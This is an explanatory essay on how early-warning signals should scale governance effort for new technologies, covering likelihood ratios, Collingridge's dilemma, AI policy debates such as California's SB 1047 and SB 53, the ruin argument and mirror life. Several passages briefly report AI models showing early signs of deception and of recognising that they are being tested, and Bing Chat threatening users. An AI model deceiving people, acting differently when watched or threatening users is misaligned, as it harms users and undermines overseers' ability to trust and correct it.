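# Using early-warning signals to decide how much governance effort a technology needs

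## What early-warning signals are and why timing matters

Governments, research funders and laboratories have to decide how much effort to put into governing a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. An early-warning signal is an observation that changes how likely serious harm from the technology seems, and that comes before the harm is widespread. It may be a theoretical argument, an odd laboratory result or an accident that nearly killed someone. Most signals leave much doubt, and whoever receives one has to decide how strongly to respond.

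An agency with forty staff and a fixed budget might have four technologies to consider: a new family of industrial chemicals, a method for altering viruses, a reactor design and a class of AI systems. None of them has yet caused a catastrophe. The agency cannot investigate all four thoroughly, since any time it spends on the reactor is unavailable for the viruses. It has to decide how to divide its governance effort, meaning the money, staff, attention and legal force used to steer a technology.

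### A ladder of effort and a ladder of signals

The cheapest thing the agency can do is watch, by reading the literature and talking to developers. It can also study the hazard by paying for research. Next, it can require developers to report what they are building, how they test it and what goes wrong. Lawyers would call this a process rule, since it governs how developers work and leaves them free to build and sell. A restriction goes further by limiting what they may build, sell or use, and prohibition is the strongest measure. Each step is generally more expensive and harder to undo than the one before.

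Even the second step often gets little money. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) reviews two decades of public EU research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. About 3% of the €28.5 billion budget went to investigating potential hazards.

Signals can also be ranked, and the lowest rank is theoretical argument, which means reasoning from how a technology works to the harm it could do. Some of the evidence on advanced AI is theoretical. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with more than 100 contributing experts, notes that the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity is now robust. For risks that future capabilities may bring, researchers still rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

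The next signal is expert concern. In 1925, senior public health scientists warned against putting lead in petrol, decades before regulators had independent research to rely on.

A laboratory precursor is a result under controlled conditions that resembles a step towards the harm. In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

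A near miss is a real-world failure that does not lead to the worst outcome. A well-known case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, it exposed the public to radiation at levels so low that the projected number of deaths is zero.

The strongest early-warning signal is measured harm, and it need not involve many victims. According to the European Environment Agency, just four to seven cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm were enough to bring prompt regulation of the drug diethylstilboestrol, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP.

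A theoretical concern can gain empirical support over time. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the AI report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and that empirical evidence had begun to appear. The examples included early signs of deception and of models recognising that they are being tested.

Most signals on the lower rungs are weak, meaning they shift the odds of danger modestly and leave much doubt. A strong signal, sometimes called a high-fidelity signal, leaves little doubt. Law and policy have long had terms for this difference. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies on early warnings (2001) describes levels of proof that range from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. Neither the ladder of signals nor the ladder of proof determines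 how their levels should correspond, and people disagree about how high a signal must be to justify study, reports, or a ban.

### How far a signal moves the odds

The standard measure of a signal's strength is the likelihood ratio. It is how many times more probable the signal is if the technology is dangerous than if it is not. Multiplying the odds of danger before the signal by this ratio gives the odds after it.

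new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the agency gives one of its technologies a 2% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 49. A laboratory precursor then turns up with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds to 5 to 49, a probability of 5 out of 54, or about 9.3%. The odds are still nearly ten to one that the technology is harmless, but a signal that falls far short of proof has raised the estimate of danger more than fourfold.

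Whether 9.3% is high enough to act on depends on how bad the harm would be and what the measure costs, neither of which the ratio includes.

The ratio depends on how often harmless technologies produce the same signal, not only on the signal's rung. Those four to seven cancers were strong evidence because cancers of that type hardly ever occur otherwise. Civil aviation is extremely safe even though it records many small failures, so one more near miss is weak evidence that flying is dangerous.

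A record without accidents is also evidence, though often weaker evidence than it seems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that nine successful launches preceded the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every flight would still survive nine flights about 69% of the time. Compared with a shuttle that never fails, that is a likelihood ratio of 0.69, so nine safe flights would lower a 2% estimate that the shuttle is the dangerous kind to only about 1.4%.

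A second signal with a ratio of 5 would raise the agency's odds further, from 5:49 to 25:49, or a probability of about 34%. This holds only if the second signal is independent of the first. Warnings from ten experts who have all read the same alarming paper are closer to one signal than to ten.

### False alarms, misses and time

A false alarm is a warning about a danger that was not there. A miss is a real danger that drew no warning, or none that anyone acted on. An agency can have fewer false alarms by accepting more misses, or fewer misses by accepting more false alarms.

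Suppose the agency reviews 1,000 technologies, of which 20 are dangerous (the same 2%). The precursor with the ratio of 5 appears in half of the dangerous ones and a tenth of the harmless ones. An agency that acts whenever it appears will catch 10 of the dangerous technologies, miss the other 10 and raise 98 false alarms. The table compares this with the results of a lower and a higher threshold.

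| Bar for action | Dangers caught | Misses | False alarms | Chance that a flagged technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: any serious argument | 16 | 4 | 294 | 5% |
| Middle: a precursor with a ratio of 5 | 10 | 10 | 98 | 9.3% |
| High: measured harm, seen in time | 4 | 16 | 1 | 80% |

If the agency lowers the bar, it flags more of the dangerous technologies but also more of the harmless ones. Because harmless technologies are much more common, false alarms increase quickly. Moving the bar cannot reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, but better evidence can if it separates the two groups more cleanly, which is one reason to fund more study. The harm from false alarms also depends on how the agency responds. If it only watches the flagged technologies more closely, 294 false alarms take up some staff time, but if it bans them all, society loses 294 harmless and perhaps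 very useful technologies.

The words "seen in time" in the last row matter because a warning helps only if the lead time is longer than the response time. Lead time is the time between a signal and the point after which action no longer prevents the harm. Response time is the time it takes to notice the signal, decide, make a measure and have it take effect. When a signal grows stronger as the harm approaches, the lead time shrinks as the signal strengthens.

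For each case study in *Twelve late lessons*, which covers 1896 to 2000, the European Environment Agency began by asking when the first credible scientific early warning came and when the responsible bodies acted or failed to act. The gap between those dates roughly measures response time. With smoking and lung cancer, the agency finds, more than forty years of research and debate passed, from the 1940s to the 1980s, before governments applied what scientists knew. Governments could have taken precautions against a likely hazard in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the 1990s they could only act to prevent a known harm. A quicker response is possible. Johnson & Johnson took CFCs out of its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole.

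### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why timing is difficult is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that to avoid a harmful effect, people must know that the technology has or will have it, and they must still be able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people could control the technology but do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

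Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the leaded petrol or the effects on social life. By the time the harms were clear, the car was hard to change because so many other technologies depended on it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) uses Collingridge's names for these two problems, the "prediction horn" for the first and the "control horn" for the second.

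Collingridge would have objected to the likelihood ratios above, because he held that people who decide about a new technology do so in ignorance and cannot assign probabilities. He expected efforts to improve prediction to fail, and recommended making choices that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), observe that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the arguments around it.

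Croy objects that knowledge comes by degrees. People could foresee the consequences of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of the motor car in 1908, and for most technologies they can foresee some consequences but not all. He adds that Collingridge's remedy needs prediction too, since nobody can judge how much to give up to keep a technology easy to correct without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. This seems right, and weak signals are worth having because they provide partial knowledge while change is still fairly easy. But this doesn't mean anyone can state the ratios precisely, and a figure such as 5 is a judgement when a technology has no close precedents.

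The record since 1980 is also evidence against the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of success in industrial democracies at limiting pollution and other hazards. One reason is that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, as when a new kind of factory emits substances whose behaviour chemists already understand. Another is that nuclear and aviation engineers built precaution into equipment and training from the start. Control has been harder where the mechanism of harm was new, where the risk depended on how people and politics responded, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. Where regulators let a problem grow and then caught up, the article counts this as success only if nature was resilient enough to avoid sudden collapse or irreversible change.

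### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described this problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", and Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 edition around it. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

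Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to change, but here the rule can become hard to change as well. Some governments, for instance, decide which AI models need extra care by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which may weaken any threshold based only on training. Rules are likely to fall behind in this way because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

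Some of the evidence already exists, but policymakers cannot see it. Developers know how their models did on internal tests and keep much of this private. When Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the faults but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on what had caused them. They conclude that if disclosure rules must themselves wait for strong evidence, that evidence will come more slowly, so the supply of signals depends partly on how much effort governments have already made.

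### Where the views divide

There are four competing views on how strong a signal must be to justify governance effort. The first is that costly or binding measures should wait until someone has shown harm, because premature rules also do damage. The precautionary view is that a plausible threat of irreversible harm justifies action without proof. Those who reason from expected loss would match effort to the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, whatever the level of evidence. Those who follow Collingridge favour small, easily reversed steps that provide information.

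Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is how often early warnings turn out to be right, since a poor record would favour waiting. The second is whether strong evidence arrives early enough to be useful. The third is whether decision-makers act on warnings at all, because if they ignore even strong warnings, a better signal will not help much.

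## The case for waiting until harm is shown

People who hold this view generally want officials to watch a new technology, pay for research on it and strengthen society's general defences, but to hold back burdensome restrictions until there is good evidence of harm. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen colleagues made this argument about AI in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). If policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", they wrote, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". On this view, a ban needs stronger evidence than a duty to report because it commits a government to more.

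### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the view its fullest defence in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). He had stated its core idea nine years earlier, within days of the Three Mile Island accident, in a letter to the journal that had published his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". He wrote to explain why the accident did not refute the article.

Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error* that people learn what is safe mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. The title refers to the opposite rule, that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He thought the steam engine would certainly have failed that test. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because there is no end to the hypothetical harms to rule out. And first models are rarely reliable. Engineers remove the faults as they gain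 experience, which they cannot do if nobody builds a first model.

Wildavsky distinguished two ways of coping with danger. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience means being able to recover from harms that nobody predicted. Banning a drug is anticipation, while an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience. *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his 1988 book, argues that anticipation is the better strategy only if people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on what they know. If they don't know these things, they do better to build up resources that are useful in almost any emergency. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, lists these resources as organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication.

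The argument relies most on the link between wealth and safety. The same article cites an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, a safety rule that makes people poorer can cause more deaths than it prevents. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, accepts that richer societies are safer on average but doubts that each extra dollar makes them safer. Utah, for instance, was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer. This doubt is a serious problem for the argument, since a single restriction changes a rich country's income only slightly.

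Wildavsky did not want to leave everything to resilience, which he thought would overload society's capacity to respond. He would have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealt with the rest as they came. Katzman recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, and resilience for unfamiliar ones. Relying on resilience is harder to justify when an unfamiliar technology could be catastrophic, because trial and error works only if people survive the error and can use the lesson. Wildavsky's exception for the most dangerous evils seems to cover this case, but in his letter he gives no test for how strong the evidence of such danger must be.

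### What an early restriction costs

Early restrictions rest on guesses that lawmakers seldom correct later. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) cites a Deloitte survey of the US Code, which found that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. In the earlier example, an agency that acted on every laboratory precursor raised 98 false alarms. If it restricted all 98 harmless technologies and never updated 68% of the rules, about 67 of the technologies would stay restricted indefinitely.

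A rule that nobody has updated may still work well, so the survey percentages don't measure how many of the old rules do damage. The argument is also much weaker against a rule with an expiry date.

Early restrictions also delay benefits. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of encryption. The US government feared that encryption would help criminals hide their communications, so it controlled exports of the software, proposed guaranteed government access to encrypted communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and commerce possible.

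A restriction can delay safety benefits too. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the same two researchers, points out that Google uses language models to find flaws in open-source software. If developers made their models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose the tool, but determined attackers could train their own models.

Early restrictions also limit people's freedom, which a count of gains and losses leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build a model limits freedom in a way that funding a defence against a doubtful danger does not. The two authors accept that precaution is sometimes right. But in their 2026 essay they call for a stronger justification for each of these features that a government measure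 has: it restricts an activity because of harm that is expected but not yet observed, it burdens people who would not themselves cause the harm, or it bypasses the normal legislative process.

### Marginal risk and missing probabilities

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who try to make a poison succeed with a search engine and a library, and 12 succeed when they also have a new AI model. The model's marginal risk is the extra 2. A regulator who blamed the model for all 12 would overstate its effect sixfold, and might restrict the model when controls on the ingredients would also have stopped many of the other 10. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk. They expect restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment to work whether or not the attacker used AI.

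Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues made research on marginal risk one of four milestones for AI policy. The others were a taxonomy of risks, a taxonomy of possible measures and a blueprint that matches measures to circumstances.

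The comparison is sound as long as the baseline stays fixed. If officials compare each model only with the one before it, ten models that each add 2 successes will raise the total from 10 to 30, and no single step will look alarming. Casper and colleagues add that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative. Casado's condition may therefore be impossible to meet for systems that don't exist yet, which are the ones early warnings are about.

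Those who would wait also doubt the probability estimates used to justify early action. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a probability if it is based on similar past events, as when a car insurer counts accidents, or on a precise model, as when a poker player calculates the odds from the deck. An AI catastrophe has neither, so the published estimates are personal judgements, and these often differ by orders of magnitude. The benefits that society loses under a restriction are just as hard to estimate.

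Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also class catastrophic misalignment as speculative. In this scenario, an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developers' intentions. They contrast this risk with that of nuclear war, where more observation will probably not settle the odds. If research can settle a question, waiting has option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

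This gives a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but lacking a probability does not mean that the danger is unlikely. An official who waits has also made a judgement about the danger, even if she never writes it down. Wildavsky likewise wrote that "avoiding risk implies choice just as much as assuming it". Narayanan and Kapoor draw the more defensible conclusion, which is to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

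### Building resilience in the meantime

Most such measures lie outside the technology itself. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, browser protections and staff training than try to build a model that nobody can misuse. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. They also want governments to fund research on risks, require developers to be transparent, protect whistleblowers and set up early-warning systems. These measures involve a lot of governance effort, but almost none of them restrict what developers may build.

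Kapoor and Narayanan had hoped that both sides of the AI debate could agree on these measures. Their 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their economic argument but thinks AI's unexpected new capabilities justify restrictions on what companies may release. They still disagree with him, but they concede a good deal. In 2025 they stressed that AI tools tend to favour defenders in cybersecurity. They now write that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

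Kapoor and Narayanan think such limits would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are close behind the best closed ones. Those months are useful only if defenders spend them preparing, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have mostly not prepared. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and local bodies to work together for years, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. They had seen no concrete action from the US federal government even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support.

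This is a serious problem for the view in practice. Its supporters recommend preparing while waiting, and a government that only waits takes on the risk without the protection that preparation would give.

### Governor Newsom's two decisions

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to apply a standard of evidence when he decided on SB 1047, a bill covering developers of the most advanced AI models. He vetoed it in September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Several members of Congress had urged a veto, arguing that there was little scientific evidence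 that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

Newsom agreed in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis", by which he seems to have meant a study of where AI capabilities are heading. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working on this analysis with leading researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and one of Bommasani's co-authors.

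He also complained that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, however people used them, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. This objection did not depend on how strong the evidence of danger was. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied in a California State Senate press release that the companies themselves acknowledged that the risks were real and rapidly increasing. He rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

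A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the law creates a channel for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that break it. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law each year, which addresses the worry about entrenchment.

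Newsom's stated reasons changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 he asked what evidence a law should rest on. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that the new law would strengthen California's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to critical safety incidents", which makes the law partly a means of getting evidence. He had not necessarily lowered his standard of proof, because the measure had changed too. A requirement to report incidents is less demanding than liability for harm and a working off-switch, so a consistent official could ask for less proof before imposing it.

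In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom decided on more than a dozen other AI bills, including ones on companion chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). Such laws can fit the case for waiting because many deal with products already in use. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on AI's present harms.

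### Biased evidence

Casper and colleagues' main complaint is that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get. SB 1047's safety plans, for example, would have given the state some information about the risks. Casper and colleagues also argue that the evidence already available is biased, mostly towards reassurance.

What companies disclose is one source of bias in early-warning signals. Microsoft never published a report on its Bing Chat failures. Sometimes there is nothing to publish, because lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing. An engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side win a lawsuit. Companies that follow this advice produce fewer records of danger, however great the danger is.

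Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a language model that insults a demographic group, but the subtler associations that remain after developers train the insults away are harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many tests of whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected how capable the systems were. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar difficulty with social media. People can usually trace the cause of a self-driving car crash, but researchers still dispute how social media feeds affect users, and regulators have been slow to act. Waiting for proof therefore favours technologies whose harms are hard to trace.

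A run of successes can mislead too, as the space shuttle Challenger's own nine safe flights misled engineers before its tenth.

Another concern is who pays for the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen people who wrote Bommasani's article had commercial ties that it did not list when it came out. These facts give readers a reason to check the work more carefully, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

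Critics say industries have used calls for more proof to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Tobacco is a weaker case against waiting than it appears. Researchers had good evidence that smoking was harmful well before 1965, so an official who sincerely applied a high standard could have acted. The industry kept raising the standard as the evidence came in. This is a good reason to decide in advance what evidence will count, but it doesn't show that the standard should be low. Casper and colleagues also chose examples in which the warnings proved right, and false alarms should be counted too.

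Those who favour waiting can reply that biased evidence is a reason to gather better evidence, but does not by itself justify a restriction. Suppose a dangerous model always fails its developer's internal tests, a safe one always passes, and the developer publishes only one failure in five. The probability of seeing no published failure is then 80% if the model is dangerous and 100% if it is safe, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. This lowers a 2% estimate of danger only to about 1.6%, so the lack of a published failure is weak evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to raise the estimate. If the developer had to publish every result, the lack of a published failure would mean that the model was safe.

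Bias can also exaggerate danger. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it contains the incidents that journalists chose to cover. They add that AI safety research focuses on harmful capabilities, while very little is known about how attackers use AI.

Casper and colleagues accept part of the reply, agreeing that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions, though not always a decisive one. They mainly propose process rules that would produce information. The two sides therefore agree more about what to do first than their language suggests, but they still disagree about what to do if irreversible harm might come before the evidence. Even Thierer, who generally prefers flexible and informal governance, thinks precautionary limits are easiest to justify for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible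 or catastrophic. He does not say how much evidence should be required to show that a technology poses such a harm.

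## The case for acting on a plausible threat of irreversible harm

Trial and error worked for the steam engine because engineers could study a burst boiler and build a better one. Supporters of precaution are concerned with harms that nobody could correct afterwards. They argue that a government should act once such a threat is plausible, even if the only evidence is theoretical and the harm may never come. Lawyers and philosophers call this the precautionary principle, but they use the name for several rules that differ greatly in what they require.

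### Versions of the principle

The mildest version of this case is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. An official cannot ignore a theoretical argument just because it is unproven, but she can still decide that a particular measure costs too much for such a weak signal.

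A much stronger version moves the burden of proof. Scientists, lawyers and environmental activists who met in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, held that the proponent of an activity should bear this burden, rather than the public. Under this rule the strength of the warning hardly matters, because once somebody raises a serious worry, developers may not go ahead until they have shown that the technology is safe. Medicines regulators similarly make companies test a drug before selling it. That is workable because a company can try the drug on a few volunteers before trying it on more, and because regulators specify which tests it has to pass. Requiring proof that a technology will never do any kind of harm is not workable in the same way, as Wildavsky complained.

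The narrow version reverses the burden of proof only for the worst harms. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, and four co-authors argue for applying it only where harm could spread through a whole system and be total and irreversible, as extinction would be. They leave nuclear power stations to ordinary risk management because they consider even a terrible accident local. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a milder narrow version in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he says regulators should consider ruling out the worst outcome, taking into account the cost of doing so.

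| Version | Theoretical argument | Laboratory precursor or near miss | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse (Rio) | Take it seriously; cheap measures such as study are easy to justify | Costlier measures may now be worth their price | Little to add, since little doubt remains |
| The proponent must prove safety (Wingspread) | No go-ahead without proof | No go-ahead, and more for the developer to explain | Stop until the developer shows that the fault is gone |
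| Narrow version (Taleb, Sunstein) | If ruin is plausible, prevent it now; otherwise treat the risk in the ordinary way | The same, with more confidence | Possibly too late |

### The ruin argument

Taleb and his co-authors base their version on ruin, a gambler's term for a loss that ends the game. Suppose a technology brings a 1% chance each year of a loss from which humanity cannot recover. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of getting through a century is

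0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Ruin within the century is therefore more likely than not. A 0.1% chance of ruin each year would leave about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Unless the yearly chance falls, people who run the risk for long enough are practically certain to be ruined.

An average gain can hide this risk of ruin. Suppose the same technology has a 1% chance of causing ruin each year and makes everyone 10% richer in each year without it. The expected gain is 8.9% a year, because 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089, and after a century expected wealth is about 5,000 times what it was at the start. This figure combines a 37% chance of being nearly 14,000 times richer with a 63% chance of having nothing. A casino can rely on averages because it has thousands of customers, but humanity gets only one of the outcomes, and no later gain repairs the loss.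 By contrast, an economy that loses half its output and then grows by 3% a year recovers in about 23 years.

Small risks of ruin also add up. Ten technologies that each carry a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin have a combined yearly chance of about 1%. A regulator who approves them one at a time because each risk is tiny therefore leaves about a 37% chance of avoiding ruin over a century.

Harm that spreads by itself gives a further reason to act early. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that the case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence improves. Lockdowns and border closures do the most good at the start of a pandemic, when officials know the least. An outbreak that doubles every three days is sixteen times larger after twelve days, and a measure that would have contained it at the start may no longer work. Kolt and colleagues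 expect some AI failures to spread in a similar way.

An agency cannot use this arithmetic to determine whether a given technology has a 1% yearly chance of ruin or none at all. If it thinks the 1% yearly chance is 2% likely to apply, the chance of ruin over the century is 2% of 63%, or about 1.3%. If a laboratory precursor raises the 2% to 9.3%, as in the earlier example, the chance of ruin rises to 5.9%. Both figures are alarming when ruin means the end of humanity, but giving up the technology may also carry a risk of ruin, for instance if it could have stopped a deadly pandemic. The argument supports keeping the total chance of ruin low, so it supports banning a particular technology only if the ban lowers that total.

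### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that the broad version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Strict approval rules protect patients from harmful drugs, but they also delay drugs that would have saved some patients. A ban on nuclear power prevents reactor accidents, but if utilities burn coal instead, people die from air pollution. A rule against every activity that might do serious harm would therefore forbid the reactor, the coal plant and the ban that replaces one with the other. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks that come easily to mind and miss the rest. He considers the Rio version sensible, though it settles few questions.

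The narrow version of the precautionary principle avoids paralysis if only one option, restricting a technology or allowing it, threatens catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that an imaginative opponent can always think of a catastrophe that the precaution might cause, such as forbidding research that would have produced the only cure for a future plague. If a catastrophe only has to be possible to count, the narrow version is as paralysing as the broad one, so its supporters need a plausibility test that excludes invented catastrophes on both sides.

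The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed further conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when nobody can give reliable probabilities, people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the risky options could have unacceptable outcomes. The threat also has to be realistic. This seems the best defence of the narrow version of the precautionary principle, and the condition about gains matters most in practice. If a technology offers large benefits that nothing else can provide, that condition isn't met, and officials have to weigh the gains against the danger.

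Someone still has to judge whether a threat is realistic. An EU court addressed this question in 2002, when it rejected the drug company Pfizer's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The court held that authorities may act before scientists have fully established a risk, but not on mere conjecture. It said that experts should assess the science and political institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable.

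Acting on a plausible threat works less well when experts disagree. Taleb and his colleagues argued in 2014 that genetically modified crops carried a risk of ruin. Two years later, a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb's side can reply that decades without disaster are weak evidence against a rare disaster. That is true, but it is equally true of almost every technology, so it doesn't help decide which ones to stop.

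### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life is probably the clearest recent test of the narrow version. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

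Some biologists once thought that this reversal would make mirror organisms safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, suggested mirror life would be sealed off from the rest of nature and could serve as a sandbox for experiments. Church was later one of 38 scientists who warned against creating it. Their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Most of the 38 had at first been sceptical of the danger, and some had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria.

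Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA, and other laboratories are learning to assemble cells from non-living parts. If both lines of work succeed, someone could combine them to build a mirror bacterium. It could probably feed itself outside the laboratory, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are found in soil, water and animal bodies.

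The bacterium would then face weakened defences. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that the body has trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments needed to start important immune reactions, and that these proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy animal normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

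They did not think containment would solve the problem. Biologists could make the bacterium dependent on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, but it might evolve out of this dependence, or a later researcher could fairly easily remove the dependence. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat entire ecosystems.

Laboratory results support the claims about nutrients and immune reactions to single molecules, but the claim about worldwide spread is extrapolation. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, co-hosts of a conference on the subject in Singapore acknowledge that nobody can confirm some of these risks without creating the organism. An official who insists on measured harm before acting would therefore have to wait until someone created it, which Adamala and colleagues want to prevent.

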